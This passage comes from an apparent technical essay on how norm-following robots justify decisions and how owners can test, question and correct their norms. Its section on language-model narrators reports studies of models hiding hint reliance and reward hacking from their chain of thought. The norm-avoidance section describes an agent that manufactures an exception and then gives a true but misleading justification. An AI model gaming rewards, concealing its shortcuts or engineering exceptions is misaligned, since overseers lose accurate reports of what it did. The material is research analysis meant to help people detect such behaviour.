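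A program can do the second step. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes one built for a different purpose, learning a formula from a person who knows the rule but can't write it in logic. The program keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the person's answers so far. It then finds a trajectory that satisfies one of these formulas but not another, and asks the person whether that trajectory is acceptable. It can also restrict its questions to trajectories that are possible in a given environment. With a simulated teacher, it identified all 36 target formulas when it was allowed to compare every candidate, and on average it needed fewer than seven questions beyond an initial ten trajectories.

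A builder could also use this method to find out how someone who has just read the robot's sentence understood it. The method would produce a formula for that person's reading, even if nobody had anticipated it. But in Roy and Huang's example, learning a simple rule about picking up and delivering objects took 16 labelled trajectories, which is a lot to ask of someone for one sentence. The simulated teacher also never makes mistakes, while a real person who answered one question carelessly would permanently rule out their own reading. A short list of misreadings is more practical for testing owners.

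### The errand, worked through

The robot's errand norm is ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o)), and its sentence is "I must leave the store while holding everything". Suppose the shop sells only the glasses and the watch, and that the robot has money for both and can go back in after leaving. At least five misreadings are plausible:

- All or nothing: bringing one item is no better than bringing none. In logic, this is ∀o.F(leave ∧ holding(o)).
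- All at once: the robot has to carry out both items on the same exit, F(leave ∧ holding(glasses) ∧ holding(watch)).
- Whenever it leaves: the robot may never walk out without both items, but it doesn't have to leave at all, G(leave → (holding(glasses) ∧ holding(watch))).
- Promptly: the robot has to leave with the items soon, say within ten minutes.
- Paid for: only items that the robot has bought count, ⟨o⟩.F(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ bought(o)).

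Four trips and one comparison are enough to tell these readings apart. On the first trip, the robot buys the glasses and takes them out, then goes back in for the watch and leaves again. On the second, it browses for an hour before it buys both items and leaves. On the third, it has bought both but is still inside at closing time. On the fourth, it walks out with both and pays for neither. For the comparison, people judge by this rule alone whether it is better to buy only the glasses and leave or to leave with nothing.

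| Reading | Two exits | Slow trip | Still inside | Theft | Glasses or nothing? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual norm | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept | Glasses |
| All or nothing | Kept | Kept | Broken | Kept | No difference |
| All at once | Broken | Kept | Broken | Kept | No difference |
| Whenever it leaves | Broken | Kept | Kept | Kept | No difference |
| Promptly | Kept | Broken | Broken | Kept | Glasses |
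| Paid for | Kept | Kept | Broken | Broken | Glasses |

The comparison is necessary because the actual norm and the all-or-nothing reading differ only in how they rank trips that fall short. The all-or-nothing reading is the most likely misreading of this sentence, and a test that covered only what the norm allows would miss it, as a solver's equivalence check does.

The builder can learn little from the number of correct answers. Someone with the all-or-nothing reading gets four out of five, and so does someone who thinks the robot has to hurry, but they need different corrections. It is better to assign each person to the reading that best matches their answers and report how many people hold each. Some people's answers will match no reading, and the builder should interview a few of these people. Because a single careless answer can change which reading a person is assigned to, each question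 should appear two or three times with different objects.

The test could compare two wordings by giving half the participants the current sentence and the other half "I must take as many of the things as I can out of the store". If far fewer people in the second group answer "no difference", the longer wording is worth using. Adding the three rating statements from 2019 would show whether people who say they understand the robot have read its norm correctly.

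A third group should answer without seeing any sentence, because people already know how shops work. Nearly everyone would say that the robot must not leave with an unpaid watch, however badly it phrased the norm against theft. Good results on sensible norms may therefore come more from common sense than from reading the sentence.

Common sense doesn't help an owner understand a mistaken norm, and may mislead them. Take the spurious norm "never put anything down", which the robot would report as "I must not put anything down". An owner might take this to mean that the robot must not drop things on the floor or leave them lying about, and see nothing to dispute. The test should ask whether the robot may put the wrong watch back on its shelf. The norm forbids this, so an owner who answers yes has replaced the robot's norm with a better one and is unlikely to notice the mistake. A comprehension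 test for learned norms should therefore include some deliberately wrong ones.

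## Checking that a justification is faithful to the decision

An owner can understand a justification exactly as the builder meant it and still learn something false, because the justification may misreport the decision. Suppose the robot has gone into the staff aisle for tea and soap, and says that staying out would have broken more important rules. Most owners would accept this, but it is false. The two norms have the same priority, and the robot went in because breaking the lighter one twice counts for more than breaking the heavier one. An owner who believes the justification will expect the robot to go in for a single packet of tea, when it would stay out. An owner who objects to the decision will try to change how the two norms are ranked, although neither is ranked above the other.

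In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the system reached its decision. People often confuse the two. When an agent justifies a decision by its norms, the justification is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the decision. The sentence about more important rules is plausible but unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg think may be the worst combination. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the explanation beside it shows how the program reached it.

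### Why people's reactions are poor evidence

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings measure plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness. By that standard, the 2019 ratings of the shopping robot have no bearing on whether its answers were true. Even if explanations improve people's decisions, that is weak evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the punctuation would alert them to wrong outputs, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system worked. A robot that gave fluent justifications for good decisions and garbled ones for mistakes would help its owner in the same way, even if it had invented every justification.

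One of Jacovi and Goldberg's reasons is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the system would not need the explanation. That is a fair description of a large neural network, but not of a temporal-logic planner, which keeps its norms, weights and calculations in a form that an engineer can read and check an answer against. The owner at home usually can't do this. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a claim of built-in interpretability is unproven until somebody tests it, and that applies to planners too.

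They also want researchers to ask where explanations are faithful enough to rely on, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find some input on which it goes wrong. For example, the shopping robot's stock phrase about more important rules is accurate for theft, where priorities determine the decision, but unreliable in the staff aisle, where weights determine it.

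### When the planner that decided also answers

Kasenberg and colleagues use one planner both to choose the trip and to answer questions about it. No other arrangement is as favourable to faithfulness, because the formulas in the answer are the ones that entered the calculation. Provided that nobody has changed the norms since, the answer still depends on four assumptions:

- The robot took the best trip available under its norms.
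- It knows what every action leads to, and each action has one certain result.
- It knows what it actually did.
- Its own behaviour brought about whatever the owner is asking about.

A robot with an outdated map breaks the second assumption, but its answer can still be faithful. If it reports that the tea and soap were only in the staff aisle, it is giving its actual reasons, even though it is mistaken about the shop. The fourth assumption can fail without anyone noticing. If an employee drops a watch into the robot's basket and the owner asks why the robot came home with it, the algorithm will compare the norms broken with and without the watch, but the owner needs to know that the employee put it there. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that some why questions call for a causal answer like this, which their system doesn't give.

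The assumption about the best trip causes the most trouble. Suppose only the soap is in the staff aisle, and the robot goes in because a programmer stopped its value iteration too early. Going in carries a penalty of 5, and staying out would have carried a penalty of 3. When the owner asks why it went in, the algorithm finds the better trip and uses it as the foil, but it has no response for a foil that is better than the actual trip. One of its stock endings falsely attributes the choice to more important rules. The other says that staying out would not have broken more important rules, which makes a mistake sound like a free choice. If the owner asks how staying out would have been worse, the only template for that question would have the robot claim that leaving without the soap is worse than standing in the staff aisle, although its own weights imply the opposite.

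The algorithm can compute both costs, so a builder could easily fix this by having it compare them and adding a fifth response: "By my own rules, I should have stayed out."

That comparison will miss any mistake that also affects the foil. Suppose the shop also keeps tea and soap on a shelf by the till, but a hurried search ends before considering it. The robot goes into the aisle because it overlooked the shelf, and it overlooks the shelf again when it looks for the best way of staying out. It then reports that staying out would have carried a penalty of 6, when the true penalty is 0. A slower, more thorough planner, run afterwards on the saved inputs, might find the trip that both searches missed. Any practical system will need such a check, because exact planning is too slow for realistic problems and a faster planner will have to approximate.

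### When training has replaced the planner

Many agents follow a policy instead of planning at the moment of acting. A policy is a learned rule that maps each situation to an action or to a probability for each action. The designer may have penalised violations of known norms during training, but the policy may not contain those norms in readable form. Alcaraz points out that learning by trial and error doesn't guarantee what the system has learned, including whether it favours some norms over others when they conflict. Justifying a decision by citing the training norms therefore means guessing how well the training worked.

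Suppose a trained robot makes the same trip for soap. The true penalty for staying out of the aisle is 3, but the robot has learned an estimate of 5.4, so it goes in. No combination of its official norms and weights supports that choice. The faithful justification is that the robot estimated leaving without the soap to be worse than entering the aisle. This sounds weak as a defence, but it gives the builder a reason to check the training. If the robot instead spoke confidently about the importance of soap, its owner might lower the weight of missing items, even though that weight did not cause the error.

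Agents that keep a separate estimate for each norm, as some of Alcaraz's do, can at least report which estimate decided the choice. In a small environment, the builder can also solve the planning problem exactly and mark the situations where the policy makes the same choice as the planner. The robot could then cite its norms in those situations and admit uncertainty elsewhere, though making the same choice doesn't prove that the policy reaches it in the same way as the planner.

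### Fitting formulas to a finished policy

If nobody knows which norms a policy follows, an engineer can look for formulas that match its behaviour. Yuasa, Tran and Sreenivas (2023), in *On Generating Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for the one formula that best explains a given policy. Every candidate has the form

F(φ_F) ∧ G(φ_G)

where φ_F describes a task the agent eventually completes and φ_G a condition it always maintains. Each part combines basic predicates in at most two clauses. The search runs as follows:

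1. Start with a candidate formula.
2. Train a new policy whose only aim is to satisfy that formula.
3. Compare how the new policy and the original distribute their choices over the available actions in sampled states.
4. Do the same for similar formulas, and move to one that matches the original better.
5. Stop when no neighbouring formula improves the match, and repeat from other starting points.

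Comparing action probabilities gives more information than watching trips. It shows where the original policy strongly favours one action and where it gives the actions similar probabilities, even in states that a typical trip never reaches. It also helps to exclude formulas that are true of nearly any behaviour. But the search can stop at a formula that is better than similar ones without being the best overall, and the formulas' fixed form cannot express weights or priorities.

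For example, suppose an engineer who can't see the staff-aisle robot's weights fits a formula to its policy. A good candidate for the second part is G(¬inStaffAisle ∨ twoInside), where twoInside is true if the aisle holds at least two of the listed items. This formula predicts perfectly when the robot will enter, as long as each missing item has weight 3 and no other norm interferes. An owner would take it for a rule that two items justify going in, but the robot has no such rule to delete if the owner objects. If somebody raises the weight of medicines to 6, the robot will go in for a single box of tablets, and the formula will be wrong.

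Two argument graphs can fit the same decisions equally well but explain them differently, as an example in Alcaraz's thesis shows. An algorithm called ARIA takes a set of decisions and builds a graph of arguments that reproduces them. Two versions of it produced different graphs for dilemmas about whom to save, and each graph was right on 98.4% of the same test cases. In one dilemma, the choice is between two people who were crossing the road legally and five who were crossing illegally. Both graphs lead to saving the two. The explanation from one graph cites the legal crossing and the fact that neither group had more children, which suggests that more children in the other group might have changed the choice. The explanation from the other graph cites only the legal crossing, which nothing in that graph can override, so more children could not have changed the choice.

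Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, extend formula fitting to actions with uncertain results. Their formulas put a threshold on a probability. In their example, an office robot crosses a slippery floor to fetch coffee, and the learned formula is

P≥0.9[F(coffee ∧ F office)] ∧ P≥0.9[G ¬decoration]

In words, the robot has at least a 90% probability of fetching coffee and then reaching the office, and at least a 90% probability of never touching the decoration. The method starts with a set of desirable strategies and a set of undesirable ones. It goes through LTL formulas in order of size. For each formula, a model checker (a program that verifies properties of a formal model) computes how likely every strategy is to satisfy it. The method then looks for a threshold that all the desirable strategies meet and all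 the undesirable ones miss, combining several formulas if necessary.

The result is a verified statement about the robot's behaviour, and it handles chance better than a single foil does, but it still isn't the robot's reason. Roy and colleagues note that the solution need not be unique, and the threshold may be partly arbitrary. If the good strategies succeed at least 95% of the time and the bad ones at most 40%, a threshold of 50% separates them as well as one of 90%. An owner who hears "at least 90%" might think the robot was aiming for 90%.

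Fitted formulas are better suited to auditing. If the best-fitting formula includes "never put anything down" but the official norms don't cover putting things down, the builder can investigate the discrepancy.

### When a language model tells the story

If a builder lets a language model write the justification and shows it only the trip and a list of norms, the model will pick whichever norms make the trip sound sensible. It may do this even when it has the full record. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that training a system to write explanations from human examples favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

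Checking faithfulness is no simpler when the language model makes the decision itself. Current models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), this text is faithful only if the information in the prompt that affects the answer passes through it. In a typical failure, someone adds a misleading hint to the prompt and the model changes its answer to match, while its reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. The written steps may seem to support the answer even though the model reached it by a shortcut.

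According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The 2026 paper uses a different test, which inserts an error into the reasoning and checks whether what follows changes. If the model still gives the answer it would have given without the error, the answer did not depend on the altered step.

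Training can make the omissions worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run, separate from any production model, that Google analysed to estimate the effect of training on a model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking, or gaming the grader, rose by 26% in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The model did not mention about 11.2% of its hacks at the start and about 36.4% by the end. If the signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, so training on the reasoning is the likely cause.

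A model's reasoning may become less faithful even when training penalises only its final output. In the toy environments of *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*, a 2025 research note, researchers penalised models for mentioning in their final output that they had cheated. The models then left the cheating out of their reasoning as well. A builder who trains a robot's narrator on owners' approval would take a similar risk, because owners presumably prefer to hear that the robot broke no rules.

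One remedy is *Faithful CoT*, a method described in *Lie to Me* (2026), in which the model translates a problem into a program and the program computes the answer. The program is therefore the real derivation of the answer. This doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can translate into symbols, but an agent with temporal-logic norms already has its norms in symbolic form. The planner can decide, the explanation algorithm can select the norms and numbers, and the language model can be limited to phrasing them. A separate program can then reject any sentence that cites a norm missing from the record or leaves out one that was decisive. The builder should also ask the same question in several ways, including leading ones such as "You went in because it was quicker, didn't you?" The agent has already made the decision, so the reasons it gives shouldn't change with the wording.

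### Recomputing, deleting and predicting

The most direct test is to rerun the decision from the saved inputs, using the norms in the justification. If they don't lead to the robot's choice, the justification is false or incomplete. If they do, they could have produced the choice, but something else may have. For example, a trained robot might cut through the staff aisle because the route is short, on a day when two listed items happen to be there. Recomputing with the official norms would then wrongly support the explanation that it went there for the items.

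A stricter test is to delete the norm that the robot cited, plan again and see whether the choice changes. In the staff aisle with two items, deleting the norm about missing items makes the robot stay out, so that norm affected the decision. Deleting the aisle norm changes nothing, because it counted against going in and the robot went in anyway. To show that the robot took the aisle norm into account, the tester has to raise its weight instead. The robot stays out when that weight is above 6.

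The deletion test fails when two norms are each enough on their own to produce the decision. Suppose only the soap is in the aisle, the floor there is wet, and the robot has a further norm of weight 4 against walking on wet floors. The robot stays out of the aisle, and it would still stay out if either norm were deleted.

| Norms in force | Cost of going in | Cost of staying out | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
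| All three | 5 + 4 = 9 | 3 | Stay out |
| Without the aisle norm | 4 | 3 | Stay out |
| Without the wet-floor norm | 5 | 3 | Stay out |
| Without either | 0 | 3 | Go in |

Someone who deleted one norm at a time would conclude that neither the aisle norm nor the wet-floor norm had anything to do with the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this kind of error to the assumption behind deletion tests that each part contributes independently of the others. The tester can delete norms in combination, but ten norms have 1,023 combinations. The tester can also keep the cited norm, delete the other norms that could support the same choice, and check whether the robot still makes it. Here it would do so with either norm, so a faithful justification would give both as reasons, each sufficient on its own. If the policy is trained, deleting a norm requires retraining it, and the new policy may differ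 from the old one in other ways.

The remaining test uses the justification to predict choices that the tester hasn't yet seen. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version in which people are given only the situation and the explanation and must predict what the system will do. "More important rules" fails because it predicts that the robot will go in for one item. "Leaving two things behind is worse than going in" passes, though it gives no prediction for one item. Adding "for one thing, I would have stayed out" supplies that prediction. A program is often better suited to making these predictions than a person, because people also rely on common sense.

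Predicting an agent's choices cannot distinguish between reasons that lead to the same choices in every case tried. Suppose one robot ranks the aisle norm above the norm about missing items, and another gives the two norms equal priority but the aisle norm a weight of 100. They behave identically until the aisle holds 34 listed items, when leaving them behind carries a total weight of 102. No ordinary shopping list is that long, so somebody has to read the weights to find the difference. Only the first robot can truthfully say that no number of missing items would justify going in. Some accounts of faithfulness assume that two systems reason alike if they always decide alike, and would count these two robots as the same on any realistic set of tests.

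All three tests need access that an owner may not have. The shopping robot's owner sees too little to test its reasons, like the losing bidder who can't see the other bids in the auction that Finkbeiner and colleagues analyse. What the robot brings home looks the same whether the soap was in the staff aisle or by the till. A stock list from the shop would let the owner check.

### Norm avoidance

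Some justifications pass every check against the record but don't reveal what the agent was doing. Alcaraz uses the term norm avoidance for formally adhering to a norm while getting round its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people adopted dogs partly because walking a dog was a permitted reason to go outside. Similarly, the taxi waited until evening so that it would count as late and could speed. In one version of Pac-Man, the player may not eat ghosts, except for an orange one beside it, in self-defence. Eating ghosts earns points, so the player has a reason to seek out the orange ones.

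The trick works because of how such agents count violations. For each step and each norm, Alcaraz defines

V = min(0, C − D)

C is −1 if the agent doesn't do what the norm requires, and 0 if it does. D is −1 if an exception has made the norm inapplicable, and 0 otherwise. V is C − D, so disobeying a norm that applies gives V = −1. Disobeying a norm that an exception has made inapplicable gives V = −1 − (−1) = 0, no matter who caused the exception.

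Suppose the shop allows robots into the staff aisle when the ordinary route is blocked, so the norm is G(inStaffAisle → blocked). The aisle is a short cut, and the robot has a small penalty for each step. It pushes a trolley across the ordinary route and walks through the staff aisle. When asked whether it broke any rules, it truthfully says no, because the route was blocked. Recomputing confirms a violation cost of zero. A why question reveals more, because the foil, a longer walk by the ordinary route, also has a violation cost of zero, so the robot has to admit that it could have stayed out of the aisle without doing worse. But the trolley comes up only if the owner asks why the route was blocked. The justification is true but unfaithful, because it leaves out the step penalty and the value of creating the exception.

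Not every use of an exception is suspicious. Alcaraz accepts disobedience to an inapplicable norm in two situations. In one, something outside the agent's control made the norm inapplicable, and no route to the goal complies with it. In the other, the agent made the norm inapplicable while properly pursuing a goal that it could not otherwise have reached. (The printed definition condemns an agent if either condition fails. It should require both to fail, since otherwise it would also condemn a car that drives on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road, which Alcaraz counts as correct.)

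To apply this, the agent has to know whether it caused the exception. Alcaraz holds the agent responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely. If pushing the trolley gives a 90% chance of a blocked route and leaving it alone gives 10%, a robot that pushes it is responsible for the blockage. The agent records this, and its later disobedience counts against it even though V is zero.

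Alcaraz compared three decision rules built on this idea with an agent that only maximised reward, using six miniature cases. The cases differ in who caused the exception, whether a compliant route existed and whether the agent had a second goal. The reward-maximiser behaved correctly in one case. The simplest of the new rules gives first priority to minimising violations, second to minimising disobedience to norms that the agent itself made inapplicable, and last to reward. It was correct in four cases. A version that also looks for the most compliant route to a goal was correct in five. The last version, which excuses an agent that triggered the exception on the way to another legitimate goal, was correct in all six. Since Alcaraz also designed the cases, these results mostly confirm that the rules implement the definition.

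The record of responsibility is the useful part for justifications, because it lets the robot explain how an exception came about whenever it cites one, as in "The ordinary route was blocked because I had left a trolley across it."

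## Letting people question and dispute a norm

An owner can understand a justification, have good reason to believe it, and still think the robot's norm is wrong. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* describes how the owner can use English sentences to ask the shopping robot about its norms, change them or try out a change.

| Move | What the owner says | What the robot does |
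| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for the norms | "What rules do you follow?" | Lists them |
| Ask what it broke | "What rules did you break?" | Lists the violations on its trip |
| Add a norm | "You must not leave the store" | Adds the norm and rechecks the trip it has already made |
| Remove a norm | "You may leave the store" | Deletes the matching prohibition |
| Suppose a change | "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything" | Plans a new trip under the changed norms and answers questions about it |
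| Keep the change | "Make it so" | Adopts the supposed norms |

The system identifies which move the owner is making from the wording. "You must" adds a requirement and "you don't have to" removes one, while "you mustn't" adds a prohibition and "you may" removes one.

Supposing is the most useful move for an owner who isn't sure what is wrong. In the published example, the owner supposes that the robot had no errand, and the robot answers that it would have left the store without breaking any rules. The owner can then say "make it so" or drop the idea.

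When someone adds the norm "you must not leave the store", the robot reports that it violated two norms on its past trip, by not bringing the watch and by leaving the store. The second report is misleading as an account of the decision, because the robot had no such norm when it left. It would be clearer for the robot to say "by your new rule, I should have stayed".

The system has several limits:

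- It understands only the simple forms of norm that the sentence generator can express, and predicates about at most one object.
- The owner has to specify a norm exactly to remove it. If the robot has learned "never put anything down", then "you may put things down" should work, but "you can put things back on the shelf" would probably match nothing.
- A permission deletes the whole norm. An owner who says "you may go into the staff aisle" and means only today has abolished the rule.
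- A new norm outranks all the earlier ones.
- No move changes a weight, or the priority of an existing norm.

### From words to a formula

The 2019 system parses sentences with a combinatory categorial grammar, in which each word's entry specifies what the word can combine with. "Holding", for example, needs an object after it. The parser combines the words into predicates, and a further step turns phrases such as "leave the store while holding something" into temporal logic. The results are predictable, but a person has to write the entry for each word.

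The paper describes "leave the store while holding everything" as a rule to obtain as many objects as possible. But its printed grammar for users' sentences has only "for all" and "there exists", without costly variables, so a user who says "everything" might get an all-or-nothing rule instead.

Language models accept much freer wording. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) has a model split each translation into pairs, each matching a phrase with a piece of formula, so that a user can correct one piece and have the model try again. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model wrote G(a ∧ b), which requires both to hold all the time. The same mistake with "whenever you are in the staff aisle, wear a badge" would require the robot to stay in the staff aisle, wearing a badge, at all times. The user fixes the formula by changing one piece to "→ b".

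Five experts supplied 36 sentences that they expected to be hard. The best model, from 2022, got 16 right unaided and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections. The researchers made these corrections themselves by typing fragments of logic. An owner knows what they meant but usually can't write corrections in logic.

Newcomb and Ochoa concluded that newer general-purpose models are becoming viable assistants for this task without special training, but a robot that adopts even an occasional wrong norm will soon annoy its owner. One remedy is to let the translator decline. The system that Wang and colleagues built translates each sentence five times and measures how far the results agree. It averages this with a score for how well the formula, put back into English, matches the original sentence. The average has to pass a threshold, which the builder sets using n examples with known answers.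 The threshold is the most permissive one for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where R is the share of the n examples that the system would accept and get wrong, and α is the risk budget.

With α = 0.10, the results depended heavily on the logic:

| Logic | Wrong before selection | Accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relations, with a model trained for the task | About 15% | 88.9% |
| Signal temporal logic, with GPT-5.2 | 48% | 34.7% |
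| Linear temporal logic, with GPT-5.2 | 50% to 65%, depending on difficulty | None |

The budget covers all sentences, including the ones the system declines. If it accepts 34.7% of sentences, and 10% of all sentences are both accepted and wrong, then 29% of the accepted formulas are wrong. The 29% is the figure that matters to an owner whose new norm is about to take effect. Agreement between repeated translations isn't much reassurance either, because 37.5% of the signal temporal logic formulas the model produced consistently were wrong.

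These error rates probably overstate the problem for a household robot. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and the benchmark includes sentences like "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units", which an owner is unlikely to say.

Since the owner is there, the robot can also ask them questions. In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained one detector for vague requirements, which leave out a time, number or condition, and another for ambiguous ones, which have more than one reading. The system questions the user until neither detector finds a problem, then translates the requirement into a formula. On two benchmarks, 67% and 71% of the symbols in its formulas matched the reference, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system.

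Asking questions helps only if the questions are good. Fang and colleagues also had five general-purpose models ask questions without the special detectors. Compared with translating without asking, all five did better on one benchmark and worse on the other.

A clear answer doesn't guarantee the right formula, as the paper's own worked example shows. The user wants one signal to decrease for 30 seconds after another signal first exceeds 0.2, and specifies a decrease of 0.5. The printed formula is

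F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

This starts the 30 seconds at time zero instead of when the first signal crosses its threshold, and it requires the second signal to be below 0.5 instead of to fall by 0.5. The study participants who answered the system's questions had at least three years' experience with the logic, so they might have noticed these differences, but an owner would not.

The robot could instead offer the owner a choice of readings. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could list the valid readings of five ambiguous sentences. Of the 14 formulas it returned, 11 matched a valid reading, but for one sentence it found neither of the two valid readings. It usually erred by attaching a condition to the wrong moment or period.

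*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a translator that answers fixed questions about an instruction instead of generating free-form output. The questions include whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and which place that is. A program assembles the formula from the answers, so the formula is always well formed. The translator can run on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. On a benchmark about a mining rover, it made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model the researchers had trained for the task.

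They designed it to work without asking the user anything, but its questions are already in plain English, so a robot could read the answers back: "You never want me to go somewhere, and the place is the staff aisle. Is that right?" Like the 2019 grammar, it can't capture a norm that it doesn't anticipate. Schön and colleagues also offer a version for norms that nest one temporal pattern inside another. It builds the formula level by level, starting from the outermost operator, but its steps would mean little to an owner.

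### Finding out what the dispute is about

Even a perfect translation is not enough if the owner's sentence doesn't identify the mistake. Suppose the robot has gone into the staff aisle for tea and soap, and the owner says "you must not go into the staff aisle". The robot already has that norm, but broke it because the penalty for going in was 5 and the penalty for leaving two items behind would have been 6. The 2019 system would add the norm again at the top of the ranking, above even the norm against theft, which is probably not what the owner wanted.

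The robot needs to find out which part of its reasoning the owner rejects. It should first recompute the decision, in case its own norms favoured staying out and the planner made a mistake. If the decision stands, the following questions each test one possible error. The last column gives the costs after correcting it. (For the row about a norm that is too narrow, suppose that the tea and soap were in a stockroom beyond the aisle, and that the robot's norm mentions only the aisle.)

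| What may be wrong | Question that isolates it | Answer that reveals it | Going in / staying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fact | "Were the tea and the soap both on your list?" | "No, I'd crossed off the soap" | 5 / 3 |
| A belief about what was possible | "Could I have got them without going in?" | "Yes, they're also on a shelf by the till" | 5 / 0 |
| A norm that is too broad | "With nothing in the way, would it have been wrong to come home without the soap?" | "No, soap was only if you happened to see it" | 5 / 3 |
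| A norm that is too narrow | "If the stockroom had its own door, would it have been wrong to go in that way?" | "Yes, all staff areas are off limits" | 10 / 6 |
| A missing exception | "Does a missing item still count against me if only staff can reach it?" | "No, then just leave it" | 5 / 0 |
| A weight | "How many items would have made it right to go in?" | "Four" | 10 / 6, with an aisle weight of 10 |
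| A priority | "Would any number of items have made it right?" | "No" | The aisle norm decides alone |

In every row the robot should have stayed out of the aisle, so the owner's complaint could be the same each time, but the corrections have different effects on the next trip. If the real problem was the shelf by the till and somebody raises the aisle's weight to 7 instead, the robot will stay out of the aisle today. But in another shop, where the aisle is the only way to the tea and soap, it will come home without them.

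The robot should ask about facts and possibilities before it asks about norms. To find a disputed fact, it can read out the statements its justification relied on and ask the owner which one is false. If the owner thinks a better trip was available, the robot can ask them to describe it and then check each step against its map. They disagree about any step that is impossible according to the map.

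To test whether a norm is too broad or too narrow, the robot has to ask about a case without the conflict. Someone who thinks the robot should have left the soap behind may still want soap, and the robot can find out by asking about a trip where nothing conflicts with getting it. Logically, a missing exception also makes a norm too broad, but it needs its own question because the owner accepts the norm in ordinary cases. For that question, the robot has to keep the norm and the item the same and change only the circumstances.

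Exceptions and priorities are easy to confuse, since an owner with either view will say that the robot should have left the tea. The robot can tell them apart by asking, "If a shop assistant could fetch it for me, should I ask?" If the errand has an exception for this case, leaving the tea is not a violation, so the robot has no reason to ask the assistant. If the aisle norm only outranks the errand, leaving the tea is still a violation, and the robot should look for a permitted way to get it.

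If an owner would send the robot into the aisle for four items but not for three, the aisle's weight should lie between 9 and 12, as long as each item's weight stays at 3. The robot can't tell from this answer whether the aisle's weight of 5 was too low or the item weight of 3 was too high, because only their ratio affects this choice. To find out, it would have to ask about a conflict between one of these norms and a third, and choosing the new weight is a separate problem.

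The answer "no number of items" also needs some caution, because people say "never" without picturing a list of a hundred items. It is better to name a large number and ask again.

The 2019 system can handle only part of this. Its "suppose" move lets the owner try adding or removing a norm, but not changing a norm's priority or weight. The system's designers suggest that the robot could set a new norm's priority by describing what it would do with the norm at each level and asking the owner which is best. The same method would work for weights, because most people can judge a described trip more easily than a number.

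### Arguing over whether a norm applies

The 2019 robot answers "okay" to any change it can parse, and the owner never has to give a reason. In *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) have a more demanding idea of contesting a decision. They want machines to revise how they decide in order to redress issues that people have "successfully raised", which implies that something must judge whether an objection succeeds. They argue that computational argumentation is ideally suited to this.

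In its simplest form, computational argumentation uses a graph. Each node is an argument, and an arrow from one node to another means the first attacks the second. A program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, and then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the "grounded extension".

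Alcaraz makes the norm one of the nodes. In one example, the norm is that a taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's argument "the vehicle is a taxi" attacks this norm, because taxis need to pick people up. The police's argument "there is a parking spot nearby" attacks the company's argument. If a taxi stops on a city street next to a nearly empty car park, the program accepts the police's argument, rejects the company's and therefore accepts the norm, so the taxi has violated it.

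A person who disagrees with a verdict can add an argument, and both sides can see which claim the verdict depends on. If the car park was closed, the person can add "the car park is closed", which attacks "there is a parking spot nearby". The taxi's exception then holds again, and the norm no longer applies. At the staff aisle, the robot might cite "an assistant waved me in", and the owner could attack that with "she was waving to a colleague".

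The idea of giving each interested party its own arguments comes from *The Jiminy Advisor* (2018), named after Pinocchio's cricket. As Alcaraz describes it, the advisor represents each stakeholder, such as a family, a manufacturer and the legal system, by a model that produces arguments about the current situation. It tries to settle a dilemma in three steps:

1. Compare the stakeholders' arguments, which may already decide the matter.
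2. Combine their norms and knowledge, since one party may know something that changes the outcome.
3. Only if both fail, apply rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in this context.

The graph opens the reasoning to attack, which some stakeholders may not want. Alcaraz points out that a manufacturer might have to reveal trade secrets or private agreements, and that others could use its arguments against it. The manufacturer may respond by supplying as few arguments as possible.

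If two arguments attack each other, Alcaraz's version uses a ranking of the stakeholders to decide between them. If that leaves the norm's status undecided, the program treats the norm as not applying. Someone can therefore suspend a norm without winning the argument, by creating a deadlock that the ranking can't break.

These graphs suit disputes about facts and exceptions, but they help little with disputes about weights because they only determine whether a norm applies. In the staff aisle both norms applied, and an owner who objects to the weight of 5 has no node to attack.

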